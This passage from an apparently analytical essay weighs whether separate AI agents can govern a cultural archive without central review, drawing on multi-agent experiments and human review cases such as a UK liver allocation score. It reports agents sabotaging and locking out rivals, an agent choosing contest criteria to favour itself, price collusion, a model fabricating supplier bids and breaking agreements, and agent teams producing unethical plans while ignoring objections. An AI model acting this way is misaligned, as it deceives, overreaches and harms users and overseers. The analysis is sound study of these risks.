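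This is encouraging for the archive because instructions are easy to give. The archive could tell each agent that it is responsible for anything it learns about a restriction, even if the recording is on another agent's list. But the clinic's agents had a written procedure that defined urgency and specified whose appointment could be moved. The archive would have to write an equally clear procedure for deciding whose objective yields.

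### Payments made too early

In the group-order setting, four colleagues share a $92 budget for dinner. One of them, Darius, has coeliac disease and has left a note asking the team to order him two cheap side dishes instead of expensive certified gluten-free dishes, so that the others can eat properly. The order that follows his request costs $91.90.

An agent could pay for the order before it had processed the latest messages. Across 25 scenarios and four models, somebody had sent the user's request to the paying agent in 94 to 99 per cent of the runs that ended in an order or booking. The agent had received it before paying in only 47 to 67 per cent of those runs. The final order matched the request in 56 to 68 per cent of the runs where the agent had received it in time, and in 19 to 36 per cent of the rest.

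So the delay explains a lot, but even the agents that had the request often ignored it. In roughly two thirds to three quarters of runs, depending on the model, some agent made a change that went against the request, such as adding a dish the user had declined. In more than half of the runs with Claude models, an agent also made an unsupported claim about a person, according to another Claude model that judged the transcripts. Paliskara and colleagues did not check those judgements against human ones, and they do not say that the unsupported claims or the unwanted changes caused the poor results.

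Letting only a lead pay made little difference when the researchers reran cases in which the team had failed. With Opus 5, the team honoured the request in 45.5 per cent of plain reruns and 47.4 per cent of reruns in which only the lead could pay. The rate was 73.1 per cent when software blocked payment until the agent had read all its messages. For Sonnet 5, the same three figures were 30.3, 29.4 and 62.3 per cent. Written rules against paying early and overriding others also helped, but the teams still did much worse than the coordinator.

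An archive could easily copy the software block. Suppose a family asks for a lullaby to stay closed while they are in mourning, and the agent that runs the website publishes it without reading their message. A program that refuses to publish while messages are unread would prevent that, but it would not stop an agent that had read the message and published anyway.

### How much of the gap comes from separation

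In the budget, queue and clinic settings, at least one remedy let a team outperform its coordinator while each user kept a separate agent, so separation can't be the whole cause of the teams' weaker results. A coordinator sees every request from the start and can't leave the ranking to anyone else. A team lacks both advantages unless someone supplies them, as several of the remedies did.

The comparison is slightly unfair to both sides. The clinic's coordinator never got the three rules that helped the team so much, and it might have improved with them too. The researchers also wrote their remedies after studying the failures. But they had selected the clinic scenarios so that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could succeed with 80 per cent of patients, which favoured the coordinator in the original test. They showed that a well-instructed team can beat a coordinator with ordinary instructions. A test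 that gave both sides equally good instructions would better show the effect of using separate agents.

An archive would also have trouble knowing which remedy it needed. Paliskara and colleagues report that the fixes depended on the environment. The budget needed a lead and clear priorities, while the group order needed a block on early payment. They learned this by letting simulated teams fail many times. An archive could rehearse the same way with invented recordings, but it can't learn from failures with real ceremonial songs.

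### Teams that share a goal

Teams look better in some other experiments. Dochkina's is the largest, with more than 25,000 task runs, eight models and up to 256 agents. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, compares several ways of organising a team, of which three matter here:

- One agent assigns a role to each of the others, and they then work in parallel.
- The agents work in a fixed order. Each one sees the finished work of those before it and chooses its own role, or decides to sit out.
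- All the agents choose roles at once, with only a record of past roles to guide them.

On complex tasks such as planning a change of security system, sixteen Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents scored 0.875 when working in a fixed order and 0.767 when working under a coordinator, on a scale from 0.25 to 1. The fixed order therefore did 14 per cent better, and it did about 12 per cent better with two other models. In a smaller trial with an older model, the fixed order scored 0.724, the coordinator 0.640 and fully autonomous agents 0.503. The autonomous agents often duplicated one another's roles because they could not see what the others were choosing.

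"Coordinator" means something different in Dochkina's experiment, which is why the result seems to contradict those from the clinic and the budget. Dochkina's coordinator assigns roles before any work is done, and its workers don't see one another's results. The budget coordinator has all the requests and makes all the decisions itself. In Dochkina's experiment, the agents working in a fixed order have the best information because they can build on finished work. The fully autonomous agents are more like the silent teams, which also did badly.

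The agents also shared one mission, and none had a user who would lose out if another agent's contribution won. The 14 per cent comes from tasks without conflicting interests. Performance fell sharply on tasks that had them, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.594 in the fixed order, down from 0.875. When agents share a goal, later ones fill the gaps that earlier ones leave, but in the archive a later agent might undo the earlier agents' work. If the access agent went last, it could reopen whatever the cultural sensitivity agent had closed, so the order would affect whose objective prevails.

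Finally, a language model scored the written answers for accuracy, completeness, coherence and usefulness. Dochkina acknowledges that such judges may give longer answers higher scores. A plan that has passed through sixteen agents is likely to look thorough on paper. Paliskara and colleagues instead scored outcomes from records of whether each job finished.

Coding tests also suggest that how a team is organised matters more than how many agents it has. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* describes more than 650 programming tasks for pairs of agents, chosen for their potential for conflict. On CooperBench (2026), the benchmark built on such tasks, a single agent completed 56 per cent of tasks, two agents that shared only a code repository completed 51 per cent, and a team with a lead, a shared task list and a shared notepad completed 61 per cent.

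### When it pays to divide the work

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, an arrangement and a set of tasks. Every arrangement had the same tools and about the same amount of computing. In the table, a central team has one agent that delegates work and combines the results, a peer team makes decisions by discussion, and independent agents never communicate. The fourth kind of team mixed central control with discussion. The percentages compare each team with the single agent.

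| Task | Central team | Peer team | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +75% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 0% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | −1% | +6% | −11% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −50% | −42% | −70% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, since one can read regulatory filings while another looks for news, but the Minecraft tasks are not. To build a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the wall. A central team used separate agents to look up the recipe, check the materials and make the wall, although only the last was necessary. In the archive, describing 400 unrelated recordings is easy to divide, but deciding which songs in a ceremonial cycle to open is not, because each decision affects the next.

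Teams of peers did about as well as centrally coordinated teams, or slightly better, on three of the four tasks. This supports the premise in a limited way, in that agents with a common goal don't need one of them in charge. Neither kind of team reliably beat a single agent. Adding agents tended to worsen results once a single agent could already complete more than about 45 per cent of the tasks, a threshold that better models will pass more often. Lin (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, found much the same with the older model GPT-4.1. At most one of six multi-agent systems beat a single agent on average across ten benchmarks, while the other five trailed by 2.6 to 11.3 points and cost more.

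*Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), which summarizes an earlier version of the study with 180 configurations, presents central coordination as a safety feature. It reports that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and central teams only 4.4 times, because the central agent catches mistakes before they spread. The full paper, which covers 260 configurations, explains that these figures estimate the extra computing work that coordination failures cause. When Kim and colleagues counted failed tasks instead, the teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. An archive therefore shouldn't expect a central agent to reduce the number of songs it publishes by mistake to a quarter.

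Coordination can also be partly central and partly separate. Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, built a system with a parameter that ranges from 0 to 1. At 0, a central agent plans the work, chooses workers and reviews their results. At 1, each agent decides for itself whether to do a task, split it or pass it on. In between, a program breaks each question into pieces and uses a weighted random choice to send each piece either to the central agent or to the agents that decide for themselves. The researchers tested fifteen settings on five sets of reasoning questions, and ran one of those sets with two different stores of past experience.

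In five of these six tests, a setting between the ends gave the highest accuracy, and no setting was best everywhere. These results are weak evidence for mixing central and separate control, because moving the setting from 0 to just 0.0001 raised accuracy from 21.7 to 75.0 per cent on one set of questions and from 24.3 to 41.1 per cent on another. At 0.0001, practically every piece still goes to the central branch, so the main change from 0 is that the program has split the question up. Peng and colleagues think that splitting the task may account for part of the gain, but they cannot isolate its effect because the way the system combines answers changed too.

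Each of these questions had one right answer, and every agent was trying to find it. The archive's agents pursue different objectives, so they could still disagree about each piece of the work, however many pieces they split their 400 recordings into.

### Steering agents with opposed objectives

Direct tests of agents with opposed objectives are rarer. *Dynamic Governance of Multi-LLM Agent Systems for Collaborative Conversational Outcomes* (Liss, Desmond and Gil Gallego, 2026) reports a simulation of about 60,000 visits to a financial company's website. One agent tries to persuade a visitor to speak to a financial adviser, and a second agent plays the visitor and resists. A separate control program chooses the first agent's approach from four options and adjusts the conversation at every turn. With the control program, 78.1 per cent of visits ended in both contact with an adviser and a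 real drop in the visitor's resistance, compared with 46.1 per cent when the first agent had only a written instruction.

Liss and colleagues describe this as steering two agents towards a jointly optimal outcome, but success here mostly means meeting the company's goal. They acknowledge that some visitors would be better off reading about pensions on their own. The program also limits how much resistance the visitor's agent can report on each turn. The equivalent in the archive would be a controller that picked the access agent's best argument for D and stopped the cultural sensitivity agent from scoring D below some minimum. This would make the agents agree more often but protect the community less.

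The control program is also far from central review, because it pushes towards a result without anyone checking whether that result is good. None of the experiments with coordinators and teams tests central review either. A team lead makes the plan, and the software block in the group order checks only whether an agent has read its messages. The central agents that Kim and colleagues and Peng and colleagues used do check their workers' results, but they planned that work themselves, and nobody can overrule them. Even the Opus 5 coordinator in the clinic failed with about one urgent patient in six, and the researchers did not test whether an independent reviewer would have caught those cases before the deadline.

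## Conflict, collusion and dropped constraints among AI agents

The agents in those tests mostly failed by doing nothing, acting too early or not using what they knew. Agents can also work against each other. An archive that relies on the utilitarian sum needs its agents to report their scores honestly and to accept results they scored low. If the program chooses D, the access agent has to leave alone the songs that the classifier blocked, and the cultural sensitivity agent has to let the cleared ones go online.

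### Three agents and three languages

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on agents that had no agreed way to settle a dispute. Anthropic ran three copies of one Claude model and told each to rewrite the same server software in a different programming language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. The instructions conflicted, so at most one agent could fully succeed, and at first no agent knew the others existed. Each model was tested in 120 episodes of up to four hours each.

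Every model tested soon assumed the other agents were obstructing it on purpose and began to sabotage them. Agents stopped one another's programs, locked one another out of the shared computer and disguised their own code to protect it.

Anthropic counted an episode as settled by force if one agent won by cutting off the others' access, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agents agreed on a resolution. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of episodes ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most were settled by force or not at all.

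The agents could reach truces once they realised that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions. In many of these episodes, they apologised in written notes, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to intervene. So even the truces often depended on someone with authority over all three agents, and the archive would be giving that up.

The 98 per cent figure also doesn't measure what happened before the truce. In some episodes with the Mythos models, one agent won by force and only later gave the others their access back. A late truce is good enough for software, which the agents can restore, but not for a funeral song published during the fight, because publication can't be undone.

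Mythos 5 agreed on truces far more often than the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, but Anthropic warns that the ability to settle conflicts does not automatically come with other abilities. Its Mythos models often locked the other agents out before negotiating, and a more capable agent can take forceful action faster.

The staged setup made conflict likely because the agents had incompatible instructions, no warning about one another and enough control over the shared computer to do damage. An archive could tell its four agents about each other, have them settle disputes by the sum of their scores and deny them the power to lock anyone out. I would expect far less sabotage then, though nobody has tested this.

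No one knows how often such conflicts occur in ordinary use. Anthropic modelled the experiment on behaviour it had seen in a real deployment, but does not say how often that behaviour occurred. Developers' safety reports contain hardly any tests of groups of agents, according to Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an article for the Cooperative AI Foundation.

### A contest that one agent designed

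In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents stopped fighting by inventing a tournament. They compared how well the application performed in each language, and the winner kept the software.

The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral enough for the others to accept but on which Rust would probably win. In its private reasoning, it called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled" and warned itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two agents conceded and gave up what their users had asked for.

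Rust programs tend to run fast, so a performance test suited the Rust agent. A test of how easily the existing staff could maintain the code might have had a different winner. Both criteria are reasonable, and the choice between them largely decides the result.

The archive's agents would have the same opportunity if they wrote their own rule for adding up scores. The access agent could propose rescaling every objective's scores to run from 0 to 1, which sounds fair and makes A beat D by 2.57 to 2.54. The preservation and efficiency agents each score A and D equally, so neither has a reason to object. Only the cultural sensitivity agent would lose, because its score falls from 4 to 0. The proposal could pass with one agent in favour, two indifferent and one against.

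The tournament had some merit because it replaced sabotage with a measurement that all three agents could check, and a self-interested proposal can still be good. When people negotiate for themselves, their consent gives the rule some authority. But these agents were acting for users, and the users who wanted Go and TypeScript had not agreed to a contest. Under Anthropic's definition, an episode like this still counts as a truce if every agent accepts the outcome.

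An archive can avoid the problem by fixing the scales and weights before any agent sees the options and not letting the agents change them. The weights may still be wrong, but an agent can't choose them to suit a particular result.

### Agents that cooperate too well

Collusion is a different problem, in which agents cooperate at someone else's expense. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a Bertrand game, a standard model in which sellers of the same product compete on price. All paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny using the public list of offers.

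Suppose three sellers each pay $10 per item, and 30 customers would each pay up to $15 for one. If competition pushes the price down to $10, the sellers make no profit. If they all charge $15 and share the customers equally, each makes $50, and the customers pay $150 more in total. If each seller's score is its profit, a program that maximised the sum of the scores would choose the cartel, because it raises the sum from 0 to 150.

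Separate agents may therefore find the largest sum without protecting people whose interests it leaves out. In the archive, one such person could be a donor who relied on a promise that none of the four agents represents.

Removing the agents' private messages might not prevent collusion in the archive either. The access and efficiency agents both gain if they exaggerate in favour of A together. If the archive made hundreds of similar decisions and published the scores each time, the two agents could learn to collude from those scores alone. This is a guess based on the pricing game, in which the agents all wanted the same thing.

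The sellers in that game were also much alike, which may have helped them anticipate one another. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. Most of their agents ran on versions of DeepSeek-R1, an open model, and set prices over many rounds. A "patient" agent had instructions to maximise long-run profit, while a "short-sighted" one pursued immediate profit.

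| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and a simpler learning program | 2–8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in patience or data weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. Running an archive's agents on models of different sizes therefore may not keep them from colluding. Unequal data might help, but the agents need shared evidence to agree on their forecasts.

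In a group of five, these agents could not sustain collusion, whereas Anthropic reports collusion in experiments with three to eight agents. Both results could hold, because the models differed and some of the Claude agents could send private messages. They suggest that nobody should quote a single number of agents as safe.

Models from different companies also collude, though they don't reliably keep their agreements. Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines for a simulated year. According to Vending Times (2026), the models began coordinating prices once they learned they would compete on the same busy street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Opus 5 also made the most money, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows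 Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that it fabricated supplier bids.

Customers gain when a cartel member cheats, but an archive would not want agents that break their agreements. Training agents to be tougher or more cooperative may only replace one problem with another. Anderson points to an earlier Claude model that lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in a similar simulation. Anthropic traced this partly to training meant to help the model resist hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared from Opus 4.8 when the company left that training out. But agents that defer readily to a group are easier to draw into collusion. Anderson thinks researchers are far from knowing how to balance toughness and cooperation.

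### When every agent has the same idea

A shared system can fail even when no agent is hostile. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests, or about one in 20,000.

Each agent could improve its chances by asking more often, just as each copying job gained by using the archive's own machine. The problem is worse when the agents are similar, because copies of one model tend to think of the same trick. In another of Anthropic's tests, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate lines of work on a game exactly the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do, the agents settled on the same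 strategy and all betrayed one another at the same time.

This matters for the rule that all four of the archive's agents must approve an irreversible act. If each agent has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly approving a restricted song, all four will approve it about once in 160,000 cases when their errors are independent, but once in 20 when they always make the same errors. The archive's agents would fall between these extremes, since they have different objectives but might share a model and a catalogue. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more than its own did, because they will have different backgrounds and not all run on Claude.

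### How dividing the work can drop a constraint

Agents can avoid many of these clashes by keeping out of one another's way. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and had them look for security flaws in 15 software projects, a task in which they rarely depended on one another. Using Mythos Preview, these agents found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21 with about a quarter of the computing. The two methods were about equally efficient on the parts of the code that both groups had to search.

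Building something together was harder. Groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours making a fantasy game, and the older models often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Most Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided this by keeping to their own files, so they hardly worked together. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got most of their changes accepted. All the games were bad, and putting one agent in charge as chief executive made little difference.

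When each agent keeps to its own files, the agents have fewer reasons to conflict, but a requirement that applies to the whole may have no one responsible for it. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, using teams whose agents had different roles and a common goal. On 12 tasks, they compared each team with a single agent running the same model.

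Ten tasks were requests to a simulated consultancy, and these requests were based on conduct that US regulators had penalised. In one, a bank wanted to raise its lending profits by 25 per cent and mentioned that its most profitable customers were often poorer households and minority communities. The other two were for a software team. One was to recommend 50 news articles that would attract the most views, using data in which false stories tended to get more views. The other was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treatment cost eight times as much as discharge.

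For the consultancy, language models graded each proposal on its business value and on how well it followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how its models should behave. The researchers didn't need a judge for the software tasks because they could run the finished programs and count false articles or missed cases.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics, where their consultancy proposals scored 2.92 points lower on a scale from 1 to 7. Single agents refused more often, and refusals got very high marks, but the gap was still 2.27 points when Shen and colleagues left refusals out. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing who had written them also preferred the single agents', by 0.72 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only one person, who was not an ethicist, rated each proposal, so these ratings are a check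 on the grader but aren't conclusive.

In the bank example, a single agent refused to target vulnerable customers and suggested transparent fees and better loan products. A team of agents instead recommended looking for postal areas with household incomes below $45,000 and planned documents to help the bank defend itself to regulators.

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why. A manager agent splits the task and sends each part to another agent, and anything it leaves out of the instructions for a part tends to be lost. Consultancy agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections or web searches, did not consider them. A single agent saw the whole request and always considered the ethics explicitly.

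In one run of the news task, the instructions allowed at most 5 per cent misinformation. One agent in the team wrote documentation that promised to minimise misinformation but gave the limit as 20 per cent. Another agent wrote the ranking code, which put the articles most likely to be false at the top. False stories made up 88 per cent of the team's recommendations, compared with 20 per cent of a single agent's. The team's list got 4.1 million views, compared with 2.7 million for the single agent's.

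That run was extreme. The teams' ethics score on this task was 0.14 lower on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The code contradicted the team's own documentation, so the error looks at least as much like bad programming as bad ethics, though the difference hardly matters for the people who get the false stories.

Teams also failed to act on objections. When consultancy agents raised concerns, other agents ignored their emails and later stopped writing to them. In the software team, an agent whose own algorithm was more balanced approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation, which made the plan look checked when it wasn't.

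Anthropic found something similar in groups with no ethical question to settle. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts they all had favoured the wrong option, and the facts favouring the right one were split among them. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, but groups of the other models did so only 17 to 36 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance.

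Telling agents to trust a lone dissenter would help here, but it would also help liars. In a companion test, an agent chose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As that source lied more often, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85 per cent accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent.

Teams had lower ethics scores than single agents, and the size of the gap depends heavily on the model. The figures below give the gap in scores, which range from 0 to 1.

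| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |

With a newer model, the gap nearly disappeared on two kinds of task but was unchanged on the third. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with two OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in teams, and GPT-5-mini often failed to send its colleagues properly formatted emails. All these models are now old. The results show that a team can behave worse than its members would alone, but not that today's teams usually do.

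### One agent in charge of cultural sensitivity

The consultancy's agents accidentally stopped considering ethics, whereas the archive deliberately gives only one of its four agents the objective of cultural sensitivity.

Suppose the archive chooses D, and some recordings come with a handwritten note about who may hear them. The preservation agent copies the audio perfectly but leaves out the notes because they do not affect sound quality. The efficiency agent sees that few files have notes and removes the step that sends notes to the classifier. The access agent publishes whatever the classifier clears. Each agent has done its job well, but the cultural sensitivity agent gave D 4 points assuming the classifier would have the notes. Without them, D might deserve only 1. D would then rank below A and B, but the archive's records would still show it first.

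The other three agents may run on models with the same ethical training as the consultancy's single agents, so they might well object to something obviously wrong. But a restriction that depends on the singer's family is not obvious, and they are unlikely to learn it from general training.

Objections may also carry less weight in the archive than they did in the consultancy. In the consultancy, an agent that raised a concern was departing from its assigned task, which gave the others some reason to take notice. The archive's cultural sensitivity agent is assigned to raise concerns, so the others could easily come to treat its warnings, including the one about the missing notes, as routine bargaining.

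Shen and colleagues also mixed ordinary agents with agents instructed to ignore ethics. Even a few agents with that instruction lowered a team's ethics scores without a matching gain in business value. The archive's other three agents do not have that instruction, so they should do less harm, but they are not instructed to protect the community either.

The archive could make all four agents responsible for cultural sensitivity. But if each deducted points for the same harm, the sum would count it four times, and the weights would no longer reflect the archive's priorities. The archive should instead keep the scores separate and put the restriction in every agent's instructions as a constraint: no copy, catalogue entry or preview of a recording leaves the archive without its note and the community's answer. The preservation agent would then have to copy the note along with the song, even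 though this earns it no points.

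## What central review catches and what could replace it

Even if every agent's instructions include the restrictions, the agents will still make some mistakes. The sixth premise is that these mistakes do little harm, or that something other than a central reviewer catches them.

Suppose the archive's collection grows to 10,000 recordings, and the source communities restrict 200 of them. A classifier flags 90 per cent of the restricted recordings, which is close to the best results on written records, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. The archive closes the flagged recordings and publishes the others.

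| | Restricted | Unrestricted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and closed | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Cleared and published | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |

A reviewer who knows every restriction now checks the 670 flagged recordings. She releases the 490 that should be open, which improves access but doesn't protect the communities, because the 20 missed songs are among the cleared recordings. She would have to check about 467 cleared recordings to find each one. At half an hour per recording, checking the flagged recordings takes 335 hours, while checking the cleared ones takes 4,665, more than two years of full-time work. An archive's promise that a person checks every flagged recording therefore gives a community very little protection.

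### When a check is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that a decision is wrong, H the harm if it is, and c the cost of checking it. Without a check, the archive expects to lose p × H. A perfect check removes that loss and costs c, so it pays when

p × H > c

For a flagged recording, p is 490 ÷ 670, or 73 per cent, and the harm is that the public can't hear a song it could have heard. A half-hour check is worthwhile if opening that song is worth more than about 41 minutes of staff time. For a cleared recording, p is only 1 in 467, so the check is worthwhile if publishing a restricted song is at least as bad as losing 233 hours of staff time. The archive can decide this without an exact figure for the harm, by judging whether a funeral song online is worse than losing six weeks of one archivist's work. Most archivists would probably say it is.

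Real reviewers miss things and raise false alarms. If r is the share of errors that a reviewer catches, f the share of good decisions that she wrongly reverses, and h the harm of each wrong reversal, the rule becomes

p × r × H > c + (1 − p) × f × h

Suppose she catches 60 per cent of the restricted songs and wrongly closes 2 per cent of the others, each worth the equivalent of an hour of staff time to the public. She then closes 186 harmless songs to protect 12 restricted ones, and the check is worthwhile only if the harm exceeds about 404 hours. If she can't recognise the restriction, r is zero and the check is never worthwhile, however great the harm.

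Irreversible acts change the answer because they make later checks nearly worthless. If an agent misdates a recording, the archive can skip checking and fix the entry when a reader complains. But if the agent publishes a restricted song, a complaint a month later prevents only a small share of the harm, so the archive has to check before publication to prevent the rest.

The archive also can't measure p by letting an agent make mistakes for a month, as it could with catalogue entries. Where a community has a right to decide, the formula can help the archive decide how hard to search for recordings covered by that right, but not whether to respect the right.

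### The British liver score

NHS Blood and Transplant runs organ donation in the United Kingdom. Before 2018 it offered livers to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its patients according to need (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*). In March 2018 it introduced a national score for most adults on the waiting list. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives two aims: more years of life from each liver and fewer deaths on the list.

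The score is how long a model predicts a patient will survive with the liver, minus how long it predicts they will survive without a transplant. The patient with the highest score gets the offer. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues trace the score's main fault to the model counting only the first five years, a limit set because longer records were not readily available.

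Suppose two patients, aged 30 and 65, would each survive 4.5 of the next five years with a transplant. Without one, the younger patient would live 2.5 years and the older patient 1 year. The older patient's benefit is 3.5 years and the younger patient's is 2, so the older patient gets the liver. If the younger patient would actually live 40 years with a transplant and the older patient 15, the true benefits are 37.5 years for the younger and 14 for the older, and the younger patient would rank first. (These figures are invented, but 4.5 years is about what the real model predicts for most groups.) Since nearly everyone gets the same prediction with a transplant, the score mostly measures how soon a patient would die without one.

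This system had plenty of review. A group of liver doctors monitors it, according to the British Liver Trust, and the Liver Advisory Group, which meets every six months, can change it. A patient group warned about the problem with the five-year limit in 2015, three years before the scheme began. A 2019 paper for the advisory group, published by NHS Blood and Transplant, acknowledged that the scheme might disadvantage young adults and some cancer patients.

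The reviewers corrected the second of these problems. For roughly the first three years, the score rarely gave livers to patients with cancer, partly because the model predicted that a patient would live longer with cancer than without it. The scheme's own monitoring committee raised a concern about offers to these patients, according to an NHS Blood and Transplant paper for the advisory group. A revised model followed in October 2022 but kept the five-year limit. A few months later, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023), published in The Lancet, called for more transparency.

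On 11 September 2019, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes introduced an untested change into the liver scheme, which altered how many patients appeared on the lists of candidates. This technical error lasted only eight days, until 19 September, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. Reviewers seem to find it much easier to remove an unintended change than to reconsider what they chose to measure.

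The age problem became widely known in November 2023, when the Financial Times reported on a 31-year-old patient who had discovered by accident that the score existed. She then learned that her doctors could not override it and that she could not appeal. She used a web calculator built by a surgeon's research team to understand how the score affected her. A liver specialist told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority. NHS Blood and Transplant disputed such claims, saying that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years, and another 285 through other routes. So the system did not exclude young adults altogether, but Narayanan and colleagues cite a 2024 study that confirmed a severe bias against them.

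The size of the effect on waiting times is less clear. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm* cites a BBC report that younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. But younger patients already waited longer before 2018, as agediscrimination.info points out, so the score can't explain the whole gap. The score may also have saved lives. Narayanan and colleagues accept follow-up studies that found it saved more lives than the old system, although they suspect that some of the improvement came from the move to national sharing. In the official review, 10 to 11 per cent of patients who joined the list before the scheme died or became too ill for a transplant within a year. Since then, the figure has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent, depending on the year.

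In April 2025 seven patient organisations asked for an independent review of the calculation, a reassessment of the weight it gives to age, and some consideration of patients' quality of life while they wait. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025) includes testimony from people who waited for years, too ill to work. Officials presented draft recommendations that September, and NHS Blood and Transplant was still evaluating changes late in the year.

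The case is good evidence about mistakes in a score, but not about whether several agents can settle a conflict, because one program with one objective made these decisions. Outsiders saw the fault first, which supports the idea that an institution can catch errors without a central reviewer. But they had no power to correct it. The body that had the power did not use it for years, though without that body the patients would have had nobody to persuade to correct the fault.

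### A school timetable and a list of photographs

Boston's school timetable is closer to the archive's sum, because one program weighed several objectives. Many districts stagger start times so that one bus can serve several schools, which often makes teenagers start very early. *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) describes a program that let officials trade transport costs against other aims, such as later starts for teenagers. The same researchers' separate program for bus routes had already removed 50 buses and saved the city about $5 million a year.

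In December 2017 the Boston School Committee unanimously approved changes to school start times. When the district published each school's new time, many parents learned that their young children would start and finish much earlier, which disrupted their plans for work and childcare. They protested, and the superintendent withdrew the timetable before the end of the month.

The committee had reviewed the aims, but parents found the fault when they could look up their own school. Publishing the plan before carrying it out worked well because no child had yet changed schedule and the district could stop. The outcome still wasn't clearly the best one, since many teenagers kept their early starts and the parents who protest loudest don't necessarily speak for the rest. An archive can get the same benefit by publishing a list of songs it intends to release, as long as the list reveals nothing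 restricted.

In the third case, the central authority helped cause the errors. The Associated Press reported in March 2025 that the US military had marked more than 26,000 images for removal, after the defence secretary ordered it to take down material that promoted diversity. The list included pictures of the Enola Gay, the aircraft that dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, apparently because of the word "gay". It also included some people with the surname Gay. These entries suggest that the list came from a keyword search that nobody had checked closely. Journalists made the errors public. Officials later restored some web pages removed in the same campaign, including one about the baseball player Jackie Robinson's army service.

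The case didn't involve a group of agents, and it isn't clear from the published facts exactly how much of the work software did. But it shows a limit of central review. Officials at the centre wanted a fast removal, so a careful reviewer who served them would have corrected the Enola Gay entry and still removed everything the order covered. Officials could at least reverse most of these mistakes by putting the photographs back online.

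### Why a reviewer may not help

The most obvious objection to central review is the amount of work it takes. One archivist would need more than two years to check the archive's cleared pile, and 9,310 harmless songs would stay closed during that time. Hiring ten archivists would shorten the wait, but the archive would pay the same in total.

People also tend to defer to a machine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The very experienced ones classified about 82 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 46 per cent when it was wrong. The inexperienced ones went from about 80 per cent to about 20. In the archive, a reviewer who receives a song labelled "cleared" may catch far fewer errors than she would without the label.

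Many people let AI agents work without checking each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of its programming agent let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. They may be watching for trouble instead of approving every step, which is sensible when they can undo the work. These figures don't measure how many errors users catch.

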